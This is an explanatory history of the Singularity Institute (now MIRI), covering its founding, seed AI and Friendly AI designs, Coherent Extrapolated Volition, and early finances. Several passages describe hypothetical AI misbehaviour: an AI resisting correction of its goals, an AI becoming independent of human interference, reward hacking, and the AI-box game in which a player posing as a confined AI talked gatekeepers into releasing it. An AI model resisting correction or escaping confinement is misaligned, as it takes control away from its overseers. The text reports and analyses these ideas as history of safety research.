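# The Singularity Institute and the first AI safety nonprofits: funding, strategy and influence

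## What was the Singularity Institute, and who founded it?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that set out to build an artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than any human, in a way that would be good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000. It moved to California in 2005 and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013.

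Yudkowsky was the institute's only official researcher for its first four years. The institute matters to the history of AI because it worked on the safety of smarter-than-human machines when hardly anyone else did. MIRI claims on its *About MIRI* page to have been the first organisation to treat "alignment" (getting such a machine's goals to fit human values) as a technical problem.

### The ideas behind the name

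The institute used the word "singularity" for the creation, by technology, of intelligence greater than human, though around 2000 people used it loosely for almost any dramatic acceleration of technology. In a passage that Nova (2004) copied into the blog post *The Singularity Institute*, the institute listed three ways this might happen: enhancing the human brain, linking brains directly to computers, or building an AI. It explained the name by analogy with black holes, arguing that our picture of the future breaks down once the future contains minds smarter than ours, just as physicists' models break down at the centre of a black hole. It also expected the process to build on itself, since the first such minds could make smarter ones.

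The idea predates the institute. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation of machines would build a more intelligent one in an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

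Yudkowsky's preferred route was what he called a seed AI, which he described in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document he posted to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000. A seed AI starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. It uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passes human ability. The attraction is that programmers only have to write a program good enough to begin improving itself, rather than a superhuman mind.

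Seed AI is a different idea from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The term "seed AI" describes how a system might reach that level and then go further.

Friendly AI, with a capital F, was the institute's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it changes itself. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the goals good. A seed AI is supposed to rewrite itself many times, so goals that stayed good only until the first rewrite would not protect anyone.

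An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. MIRI's founders at first feared another existential risk more than AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky named nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He saw AI as the way to prevent this, and the danger was that it would arrive too late. Good had opened his paper with a similar claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." MIRI now dates Yudkowsky's realisation that AI itself would pose a problem to between 2000 and 2003.

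### The Extropians, Foresight and SL4

The founders came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, such as by living much longer or becoming much more intelligent. In the 1990s, one of the liveliest places for transhumanists to meet was the email list of the Extropians, a group with strong libertarian leanings. The standard of argument there could be high. Over two weeks in September 1998, Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and others debated the singularity with Vinge on the list, starting with whether humans could understand posthumans at all. Yudkowsky joined in a week after he turned nineteen.

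He was already impatient with talk, though, and in April 1999 he opened a separate, members-only list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about and not just discuss it. In the charter, which he sent to the Extropians, Yudkowsky (1999), *LIST: Singularitarians*, praised them as extremely intelligent and then passed on three complaints about their list: members said too little about what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and too many of the posts were poor. The new list would therefore screen its members. But Yudkowsky was also looking for wealthy backers, more than a year before the institute existed. Singularitarians had plenty of brains and not much money, he wrote, so he would relax the standard of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

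The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned mainly with nanotechnology, gave the same circle a place to meet in person. Yudkowsky was a "Senior Associate" of the institute. In May 2000 he rushed to release a new version of his main technical paper in time for one of its gatherings, and he told the Extropians he would bring it if he could print it (Yudkowsky, 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). By the spring 2001 gathering, the singularity had its own special interest group.

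Yudkowsky's other list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), sent its first email on 6 February 2000 and became the closest thing the institute had to a home community. Yudkowsky invented the scale behind the name, and explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* (2000) that it measured which ideas people could consider calmly, not which ones they had heard of. Someone at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Level four covered the most startling ideas, above all superintelligent AI. An early member wrote in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians so that people could discuss such ideas coherently, and that its main topic was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it would be dangerous. This is one person's recollection from years later and doesn't establish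 when Yudkowsky adopted that position, but it is consistent with MIRI's own dating.

### The three founders

Yudkowsky, born on 11 September 1979, was twenty when the institute began. He was mostly self-educated and had no academic post. He had published a first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web in 1996, when he was seventeen, and a first design for a self-improving AI in 1998.

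Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had been on the Extropian list for several years and met both Yudkowsky and his own wife, Sabine, there. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) told the other subscribers that she was thirty, came from Fürth in Bavaria, had worked as a foreign-language correspondent and was moving into web development and system administration. She had read the list since late 1998, rarely posting, and had moved to the United States that July. She described herself as one of the institute's directors. Brian was also a director, and the couple's money paid for the institute's start.

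Yudkowsky had been thinking about an organisation for at least ten months before the founding. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the Extropians how their own institute and Foresight had begun, including who founded them, how large the first group was, where the early money came from and when they incorporated. He added, "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," but wouldn't promise anything.

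Four months later *The Plan to Singularity* proposed a "Singularity Institute" by name. Yudkowsky argued that work goes faster when people do it full time, and that sympathisers needed an obvious place to send money, preferably with a tax deduction. A nonprofit of the right kind could also apply to private foundations for grants. He expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers.

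### July 2000

Sources disagree about whether the institute was founded on 22 or 27 July. The blog post *Yudkowsky* (2005) reproduces Wikipedia's article on the institute, which gave 22 July. The institute's own web page gave 27 July, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes that page and uses the same date. In the institute's tax return for 2000, the founders wrote only that it had incorporated in July.

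The better date to use is 27 July, because the institute itself gave it as the date of its legal incorporation. Wikipedia's date of 22 July may not be a simple mistake, since the article linked to the articles of incorporation. The founders may have signed the papers on the 22nd and the state of Georgia registered them on the 27th, but this is a guess.

Sources also disagree about who founded the institute. The 2005 article credits Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins. A later version of Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Yudkowsky alone and describes the Atkinses as his funders. The institute's own page listed Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (under her maiden name, Stoeckel) as the people who incorporated it, and MIRI still names all three. Sabine's signature as a director seven weeks after the founding also supports counting her as a founder.

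### What the institute told the tax authorities

On its annual returns for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky put it more bluntly among friends. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian, asked whether the new institute meant to do research on the coming singularity or to "exercise a belief system". He answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000) agreed in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, adding that another futurist, John Smart, was already handling the conferences, studies and promotion of the idea.

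The founders were less worried about AI in July 2000 than the word "Friendly" in the official purpose may suggest. MIRI describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The official wording comes from the return for 2000, which would normally have been filed in 2001. By April 2001 Yudkowsky was circulating a draft of a book-length work, *Creating Friendly AI*, so the wording may well reflect what he had come to think by then. Either way, the stated purpose was to create AI, with no mention of studying its risks or warning the public about them.

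The institute could not offer donors a tax deduction until the following spring. On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and would now take gifts by cheque or PayPal. A 501(c)(3) organisation pays no federal income tax on its charitable income, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A public charity draws broad public support, unlike a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company.

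In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a longer version of the news released through Foresight, Yudkowsky said that the institute was analysing seed AI and Friendly AI and beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. Its long-term purpose was still to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

In exchange for the exemption, a US charity has to report its finances publicly, mainly on Form 990, a yearly return that covers its income, its spending and what it pays its officers. Small organisations may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ, as the institute did for its first year. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000) sets the limits for the short form at gross receipts under $100,000 and total assets under $250,000. Because these returns were written at the time and for the tax authorities, they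 are better evidence about money and pay than later recollections. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page has listed them back to 2000.

### From Atlanta to Berkeley

In February 2005 the institute left Atlanta for the San Francisco Bay Area, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived. Yudkowsky settled in Santa Clara and Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director the year before, in Sunnyvale. The institute announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013, though its financial page dates the change to February.

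MIRI is now a Berkeley nonprofit with a very different message. Its research and public outreach aim to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, and it believes the only reasonable course is to stop all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. It says its earlier efforts failed to prevent what it calls the current emergency. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

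MIRI is legally still the organisation that three people from a mailing list set up in Georgia. Its *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, lists 2000 as the year of formation and Georgia as the legal home. The stated mission is now to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and it does not mention MIRI creating that intelligence itself. MIRI took in about $1.5 million in 2024 and spent about $6.5 million, covering the gap from savings. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page puts its total assets at $16.5 million.

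## What did the institute first plan to build, and why did it stop?

The institute inherited its first plan from *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote seven months before the founding. It set out a chain of software products that would end in a superhuman AI, with a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. Yudkowsky guessed that if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020. He wanted AI to forestall the danger from nanotechnology, so he concluded that it had to come ten years early and that people could not be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

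By his own later account, he concluded in late 2002 that his early design for an AI would itself have wiped out humanity.

### An AI industry in ten years

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complicated for any single project with a realistic budget to build, so he wanted the rest of the world to do most of the work, as it had with the Web. A small team would write the core of an AI and release it as open-source software, which anyone can use and improve. Companies would build products on it and contribute their improvements back to the shared code.

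Yudkowsky called the core Aicore. Programmers would extend it with "domdules", or domain modules, each covering one subject. A domdule would let the AI represent the things in that subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent something that meets the goal. A firm that wanted help with cash-flow analysis would write a cash-flow domdule, and Aicore would then apply its general planning and prediction abilities to cash flow. Yudkowsky's nearest precedent was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to chip design.

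The first market would be programming. An AI that understood source code could help people find bugs, and companies would pay for that, since information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States. The same skill would eventually let an AI work on its own code. Years of commercial use would lead to a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) that could optimise itself, and then to "Elisson", the seed AI proper. If its computers were too weak for Elisson, the institute would quietly spend a couple of million dollars renting a supercomputer for a few days.

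Yudkowsky thought that about $100,000 would get the work started, and he wanted $300,000 available to keep two programmers working for three years. He called all his estimates of development time "wild guesses".

Most of this plan lasted eight months. Timelines Wiki dates its end to 1 September 2000, when Yudkowsky declared large parts of it obsolete. He explained in a note at the head of the document that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently plan to develop in the open, and that a private team would design the seed AI in three stages. He wrote that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. In January he had thought the job needed a whole industry, but he had become more confident and now thought a small team might be able to do it. He did not give safety as a reason for the change.

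### The seed AI

The confidence came from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's main technical paper. He had posted a half-finished version in September 1998, with joke subtitles such as "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" (a "Power" was slang for a superintelligence). He rewrote it in May 2000 and told the Extropians that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived." Another version followed six days after he retired the Plan.

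The central idea was for programmers to describe the AI's code, its architecture and the reasons for that architecture in a form that the AI could understand and change. They would also give it the goal of "better thinking" and a way to judge any proposed redesign by that goal. Yudkowsky defined better thinking as representing, predicting and manipulating reality better. The AI would adopt the redesigns that passed and look for more.

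Yudkowsky expected this loop to carry the AI straight through the human level. Evolution did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, but a seed AI would get better at designing itself, so he saw no reason for the two to stall at the same place. This is a reasonable argument against assuming a halt at human level, but it gives little indication of how fast the loop would run, which also depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find. He allowed that he might be wrong, in which case the institute would have to announce a merely human-level AI and "hope for the best".

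### Flare

Flare, a new programming language, was the only part of the Plan that became a public project. The institute launched it on 23 July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, and KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch the next day.

The Singularity Institute (2001) described Flare as the first "annotative" programming language. Flare would store programs and their data as XML, a text format of nested, labelled pieces. Anyone can add a new label to an XML file without breaking what is already there. An AI written in Flare could therefore attach notes to its own code, such as what a piece was for, and use them when it changed the code.

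Under the heading "Earth needs Flare" in *Goals of Flare* (2001), the Singularity Institute promised that its programming language would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. The team was still designing Flare and hoped to start writing code in late August. The institute thought Flare probably wouldn't be ready when work on the AI began, in which case the programmers would imitate it in Python.

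Yudkowsky had admitted in the Plan that the early AI work could proceed without Flare. He wanted to build Flare first because it was easier to build than the AI and far easier to explain, so he expected it to win the institute some programmers and credibility. It attracted few programmers and little credibility, and the institute cancelled it in 2003. Timelines Wiki attributes the cancellation to technical challenges and shifting priorities, but these reasons are vague. The institute may simply have cancelled Flare because it was no longer about to write the AI that Flare was for.

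### Levels of Organization

In April 2002 Yudkowsky announced a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his last big design paper of this period. He argued that evolution built intelligence in five layers and that no single secret explains it. The layers were the code (neurons, in a person), the senses, the concepts a mind abstracts from what it senses, the thoughts it builds from those concepts, and deliberation, which uses a sequence of thoughts to solve a problem.

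He also graded how well a mind's model fits the world. At the lowest grade, the model only reflects what the mind senses. A better model predicts what will happen next, and an even better one lets the mind choose between a few possible actions. At the highest grade, the mind can start from an outcome it wants and work out how to bring it about.

The paper came out in 2007 as a chapter of the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, after its author had moved on. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, a machine-learning researcher reacted badly to it and to a 2003 recruiting page for "seed AI programmers". That is one person's opinion, but the paper had an obvious weakness. It described the parts of a mind without giving a runnable algorithm for any of them.

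### How a Friendly AI would keep its goals

None of these papers settled what would make the AI benevolent. Yudkowsky (2001) addressed that question at book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

The design starts from the AI's goal system, which determines what the AI tries to achieve and so which actions it takes. The AI pursues a supergoal for its own sake, and pursues subgoals only because it predicts that they will serve the supergoal. Friendliness would be the supergoal and every other goal a subgoal, including the AI's own survival and self-improvement. The AI would then have no reason to pursue those subgoals at people's expense.

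Yudkowsky had used this reasoning in September 2000 against an Extropian who thought that any AI would rebel against people who got in its way. He answered that a friendly AI would remove the interference, "not the humans themselves", because harming them would let a subgoal override the supergoal. But he added that the AI would of course "invent nanotechnology and become independent of human interference".

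An AI like this has a reason to keep its supergoal when it rewrites itself, because it can predict that a successor with a different supergoal would do less for the present one. But if its programmers had got the supergoal slightly wrong, it would protect the mistake in the same way. Most of the book's special mechanisms deal with this problem.

The first safeguard is called "external reference semantics". According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI treats its current supergoals as its best estimate of what the programmers were trying to give it, rather than as "correct by definition". If a programmer says "that isn't what we meant", a Friendly AI would take the remark as evidence that its estimate was off, whereas an ordinary goal-seeker has a reason to resist because the change threatens its goal.

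The programmers might also be wrong about what they ought to want. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to learn the "shapers", the principles and influences that had led them to their idea of Friendliness, so that it could redo their reasoning and correct any conclusion that did not follow. "Anchors" would help it find philosophical content that the programmers relied on without knowing it. A level above both, "causal validity semantics" would have the AI examine the whole process that had produced it. According to the same summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, this would let it recover even from an error in the goal architecture or in the idea of shapers itself. Ideally, every sound version of the process would converge on one answer. Failing that, the answers should be "sufficiently" convergent, so much depends on how much convergence counts as sufficient.

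Yudkowsky gave an example in June 2002 and conceded that the book should have included one. In it, a programmer talks to an AI named Aileen about the book's cautionary tales, in which programmers build the goal system all wrong and are horrified by the result. Aileen should recognize that her own programmers could make the same kind of mistake, and help them look for it. Yudkowsky wanted a strategy that would work in every situation he could imagine.

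In the example, the safeguards can help only if Aileen already understands what "all wrong" means from a person's point of view and cares about it. The book describes how a mind with those abilities should behave, but not how to build one. According to the LessWrong discussion *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, Yudkowsky came to regard the book as obsolete, but some people at the institute disagreed because they thought it made points that he had made nowhere else.

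### Bill Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a much simpler proposal in a 2001 article. He suggested building AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. The reward would be human happiness, which the machine would recognise from people's faces, voices and body language.

He also thought the institute was wrong to ignore politics. In a 2003 critique of its guidelines on Friendly AI, he objected that the institute trusted researchers at the leading projects to make AI safe, when history showed the danger of relying on anyone's good intentions. He wanted governments to regulate AI. Yudkowsky had expected any rules Congress passed to be unworkable. He still thought so in 2008, when he wrote *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, although by then he thought many of his old hopes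 for science and private industry were just as mistaken.

Yudkowsky's technical objection was that a machine trained to make people smile might find it easier to fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. He compared this to a well-known, possibly invented story about a neural network trained to spot tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead.

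Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise happiness better than any person does, and that no person would mistake a microscopic smiley face for someone happy. He added that the tank problem did not apply to reinforcement learning in general. Yudkowsky answered that it affected the entire field, and that if Hibbard had an algorithm that avoided it, he should publish it.

Yudkowsky had the better of this argument. A superintelligence could know that a smiley face isn't a happy person and still make smiley faces, if it had been trained to pursue smiles. But by 2004 Hibbard had improved his scheme. The machine would learn what happiness is from people's expressions of agreement, and what it learned would then be used to train its actions. AI laboratories later adopted a similar method, training one model to predict what people approve of and a second to act in ways the first rates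 highly. Hibbard's scheme might well have failed, but someone could have built a small version and watched how it failed, which nobody could have done with shapers and anchors.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky at first believed that a superintelligence would need no such safeguards. In December 1996 he argued to the Extropians that the meaning of life is probably "observer-independent", the same for every mind, and that any being that questioned all its goals would search for it. A more intelligent being would presumably be more likely to find it.

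In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from September 1998, he accepted that the new minds might erase humanity, including himself and everyone he loved, for the sake of simple efficiency. He believed they would do whatever was right.

In autobiographical essays from 2008, now on the website LessWrong, Yudkowsky described how he lost this belief. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* calls it a "mysterious view of morality", and *That Tiny Note of Discord* dates his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that people might want an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. He reasoned that Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would surely prefer to live, and felt that he shouldn't take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this. So he began to work out how to write a morality into an AI, but only as a fallback.

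*Creating Friendly AI* grew out of that fallback. Yudkowsky still thought his original view was probably right and wanted to start coding as soon as the institute could afford it. He later thought he should have stopped everything at this point. By admitting a ten per cent chance of error, and later twenty, he had avoided the shock of admitting that the whole plan rested on a mistake.

Yudkowsky finally gave up the belief because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, as he recounts in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. While working on *Levels of Organization*, he had thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, since one is blind and the other looks ahead. When a reader named Emil Gilliam suggested that his AI was still too much like a person, he had replied that people could never build anything really alien. But his story contained a physical effect that forced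 a certain outcome to occur without a mind or evolution behind it. He asked what these three very different causes of unlikely outcomes had in common, and decided that each one "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

Described this way, an AI has a model that predicts what each action would lead to and a utility function that scores the possible results. It chooses actions that it predicts will lead to high scores. A better model helps it get high scores but doesn't change which results score high. An equally intelligent AI might cure diseases with one utility function and make paperclips with another. So the programmers couldn't assume that an intelligent AI would be moral.

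A philosopher could accept all of this and still believe in objective moral truths, but could no longer assume that any sufficiently clever machine would have to act on them. Yudkowsky said his old error was treating "right" as if it meant "convincing to every possible mind".

Yudkowsky then looked again at his 1997 design and realised that, as far as it made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into all-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated this realisation to late 2002. He concluded that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. He thought this was one of the hardest things to say in his field, because people there respected those who had code or at least wanted money to write some, and had no category for someone who meant to build an AGI but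 was still trying to find out how.

This is Yudkowsky's own account, written six years later in essays meant to teach readers how to admit mistakes. He warned in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. Older evidence supports the main points. His messages from the 1990s clearly show the old belief. In December 2004 he wrote to the SL4 list that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences and used to think he could throw promising algorithms at the problem. By then he held that a Friendly AI had to be deliberate, built only from algorithms whose workings he understood. The clean break in late 2002 is harder to confirm, because in April 2003 he was still telling the list that the institute needed bright programmers.

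### The policy of May 2004

In its first bulletin, the institute wrote that under its new policy it would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the net result would be positive for all of humanity (Emerson, 2004, *The SIAI Voice*). The policy applied to its own main project, which was still to build the world's first artificial general intelligence.

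The bulletin gave no indication that the work might take decades. It described the design for the AI, a much extended version of the one in *Levels of Organization*, as "close to completion". A great deal of work remained on the theory of Friendliness, but the bulletin reported "strong progress" on a formal version. Finding developers was already a top priority. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and suitable volunteers might be able to start at once. The bulletin directed them to the recruiting page that the machine-learning researcher disliked, where Yudkowsky had written that he was trying to scare people away.

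The bulletin also contained two different standards. The policy required proof that an AI would be good for everyone, but a few lines later the institute said it would develop the theory until it was "complete enough to allow project initiation". In an appeal for Yudkowsky's salary, it required only that the theory be "sufficiently complete". Such proof may be impossible to get, whereas the people who wanted to build the AI would themselves judge whether the theory was complete enough, and the policy named no outside judge. Elsewhere in the same issue, the institute still advised anyone who wanted to accelerate the singularity to accelerate AI.

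### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The theory available at the time was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which Yudkowsky published around the same month, originally as "Collective Volition". It proposed a procedure for finding a good outcome instead of trying to describe one.

He explained "volition" with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you think the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Your decision is for A, but you really want B, and a friend who knew the facts would hand you B. An AI would do the same for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

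Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to be difficult and listed ways it could go wrong. The AI might be unable to predict what a wiser person would want, the person's wishes might contradict one another, or the wishes might be so far from the person's present views that the person could not recognise them. Yudkowsky thought the AI should hold back in each of these cases.

Unlike a fixed list of values, the idea doesn't make the morals of 2004 permanent. It also gives the programmers no more say than anyone else, so rival groups have less reason to fight over who builds the AI. But people who knew more and thought faster might still disagree about nearly everything, which would leave the AI with little to do.

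Yudkowsky admitted a more basic difficulty in the paper itself, where he divided Friendly AI into three problems. He thought that keeping a well-specified goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was fairly straightforward in theory, although MIRI's mathematicians were still working on it after 2013. He considered it moderately difficult to choose something nice for the AI to do, the problem Coherent Extrapolated Volition addressed. The hardest problem was specifying any goal at all in a way that didn't automatically wipe out the human species. An AI that works for presses of a reward button, for instance, might cover the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. The paper offered warnings about this problem but no solution, so the institute was recruiting a team while the hardest part of the theory was still unsolved.

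### Was it right to wait?

The best reason for putting theory first is that a self-improving AI might allow only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but this kind of failure could kill everyone. If the AI would also resist having its goals corrected, the programmers have to get those goals right before they switch it on. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky compared his old position to making clever arguments for stepping on ground that might hold a landmine, arguments that would seem much less clever after an explosion.

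Others in the field answered that if careful people waited, careless people would build AI first. Yudkowsky had once used this argument himself, and Ben Goertzel, who ran a rival project, was among those who kept building. In the message of December 2004, Yudkowsky replied that "being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate". That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a slightly safer project is safe, but it doesn't end the race. In the same message he wrote that someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else threw together a self-improving one. His policy could therefore succeed only if the theory came quickly or if the people who did build AI were willing and able to use it, and in 2004 the institute had little reason to expect either.

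Meanwhile, the institute had no working AI and had not tested its ideas. The closest it came to an experiment was the AI-box game, which Yudkowsky played twice in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer and talked by text to a volunteer who was supposed to keep it there. Both volunteers let him out. The games are some evidence against the plan of building an AI first and relying on confinement to keep it safe. But there were only two volunteers, both from his own circle, and he kept the conversations secret, so nobody could check what had persuaded them.

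The policy ruled out only projects with a major potential for existential risk, so the institute could still have run small tests. A small learning program rewarded for pictures of smiles had no such potential, and it could have shown how often a machine learns the wrong goal and whether Hibbard's kind of feedback helps. The institute would have replied that small programs reveal little about a machine that can rewrite itself. That may be true of the danger from such a machine, but it is a weak reason for leaving the simpler claims untested. Yudkowsky had needed about five years, and an idea from an unfinished story, to see what was wrong with his 1997 design. Without experiments, he depended on further thought and on critics such as Hibbard to find the mistakes in his later designs.

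## How was the institute funded before 2006?

For its first five years, the institute relied on gifts from very few people. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for Yudkowsky's work until late 2002, when they ran into financial trouble. After that, a handful of donors supported him, and one of them gave about three-quarters of the money the institute listed for March and April 2004.

### The accounts

*SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post, is the most useful guide to the institute's early tax returns. Its writer went through the returns for 2002 to 2009 while deciding whether to donate. The post charts the yearly totals but discusses only a few figures in the text, so most of the amounts below are limits rather than exact sums.

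| Year | Return | Income | Spending | Surplus | Balance at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Short | under $100,000 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2001 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2002 | Short | under $100,000 | under $100,000 | yes, amount unknown | under $133,000 |
| 2003 | Short | under $100,000 | under $100,000 | yes, amount unknown | under $133,000 |
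| 2004 | Short | under $100,000 | under $67,600 | $32,446 | under $166,000 |
| 2005 | Full | probably $100,000 or more | about $72,000 on programmes | yes, amount unknown | $95,105 or $165,284 |

The income limits come from the short form's $100,000 ceiling, which the IRS still applied in 2003. The institute reported a surplus every year from 2002 to 2005. The limits on the earlier balances come from working backwards from 2005.

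An exact surplus is available only for 2004. The institute entered $32,445.76 on line 18 of the short form, where a charity reports its income minus its spending, though an addition error made this figure a few dollars too low. Since its income was under $100,000, it must have spent less than $67,600 and saved at least 32 per cent of its income.

The institute's balance at the end of 2005 is uncertain because its figures disagree. Its 2005 accounts imply a balance of $165,284, but its 2006 accounts begin with $95,105. *SIAI* suggests that the institute may have left most of its programme spending out of the 2005 calculation. This is plausible because the gap of $70,179 is close to the programme spending of about $72,000, so the lower figure is probably right. Later returns follow on from the lower figure with no money unaccounted for.

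Both balances are well below the $250,000 in assets that required the full form, so the most likely reason for filing it in 2005 is that income had reached $100,000, although a charity may also choose to file it. A matching challenge led by the investor Peter Thiel opened on 20 December and may have brought in some of that income.

The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and put him on a salary in 2006. The grant amounts for 2003 to 2005 are unknown. His rate for most of 2002 is known only because he had to explain it when he lost it.

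### The Atkinses withdraw

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* budgeted $50,000 a year for each programmer. His fellowship paid him $24,000 a year, less than half that amount. The Atkinses, who were his main funders and fellow directors, also let him live rent-free on property they owned.

This let the institute start quickly and easily, because nobody had to write a grant application or persuade a committee that superhuman AI was a serious subject. But it also made the institute's only research post dependent on one couple's finances. In November 2002, Brian Atkins announced that because of "a long series of personal financial issues" he and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially. He stressed that they still thought it well worth helping, and both stayed on the board.

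Atkins added that the institute's plans and main fund should be unaffected, and that only the fellowship would need new money. Although the institute had only one researcher, it funded his fellowship separately. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that, because he was both a research fellow and a director, the institute would pay him only from gifts that donors had specifically released for the fellowship. The institute adopted this rule without being legally required to, presumably so that no donor could suspect a director of helping himself to the general fund. It kept to the rule afterwards, stating in its returns that no public funds had gone into his grants.

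The rule was honest, but it meant the institute could have money in the bank and still be unable to pay the person whose work was its main reason for existing.

Yudkowsky asked for $32,000 a year, which he thought would keep him about as well off as before. The extra $8,000 over his old rate was mostly to replace the free housing he had previously received. He could survive on $24,000 but probably could not attend conferences. An earlier major donor had already made a stopgap gift for the four months from November through February, which would have been about $8,000 at the old rate.

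If no other money came in, he would live on his savings until they reached a "danger point" and then look for a job that left him enough energy to do some of the work. He said he would consider that a failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

He didn't expect much from large foundations. He wrote that most had interests too narrow for a project like his, took many months to decide, and were run by committees whose members feared looking foolish to each other. One exception he had in mind was Ashoka, which supports social entrepreneurs, and he had already asked someone to consider nominating him. Otherwise he wanted to find small foundations controlled by one or two founders who could decide for themselves. He thought individuals were the most likely source of funding, and asked anyone who knew a suitable one to get in touch, but not to suggest Bill Gates.

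He was right about individuals. The institute kept paying him grants in 2003, 2004 and 2005, so he seems to have avoided the outside job. It is unclear who replaced the Atkinses in 2003. In April 2003 he told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director. He also planned a book on rationality to attract talented people.

Wikipedia's 2005 article, preserved in the blog post *Yudkowsky*, describes this period much more favorably. It calls 2002 the institute's best year yet, but omits that the main donors had to stop giving that year. It also says the institute's funding had doubled every year since the start. This may be true, but the sums were small. If income was under $100,000 in 2002 and had doubled twice, it was under $25,000 in 2000, when the institute existed for only five months and could not yet promise donors a tax deduction.

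### The challenge of 2004

Eighteen months after the appeal, the institute was still trying to raise Yudkowsky's pay. In its May 2004 bulletin, it announced the "Challenge Grant Challenge". The institute would first look for major donors to pledge a combined $10,000. Once it had those pledges, it would open a 90-day drive in which the major donors would match other people's gifts dollar for dollar, for a possible total of $20,000.

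All of the money would go towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The term was accurate, since even the full $20,000 was less than his old fellowship without the housing. The institute had only one pledge so far, $2,000 from Jason Joachim.

In the same bulletin, Emerson listed everyone who had given in March and April:

| Donor | Gift | Total over the two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edwin Evans | single | $7,000 |
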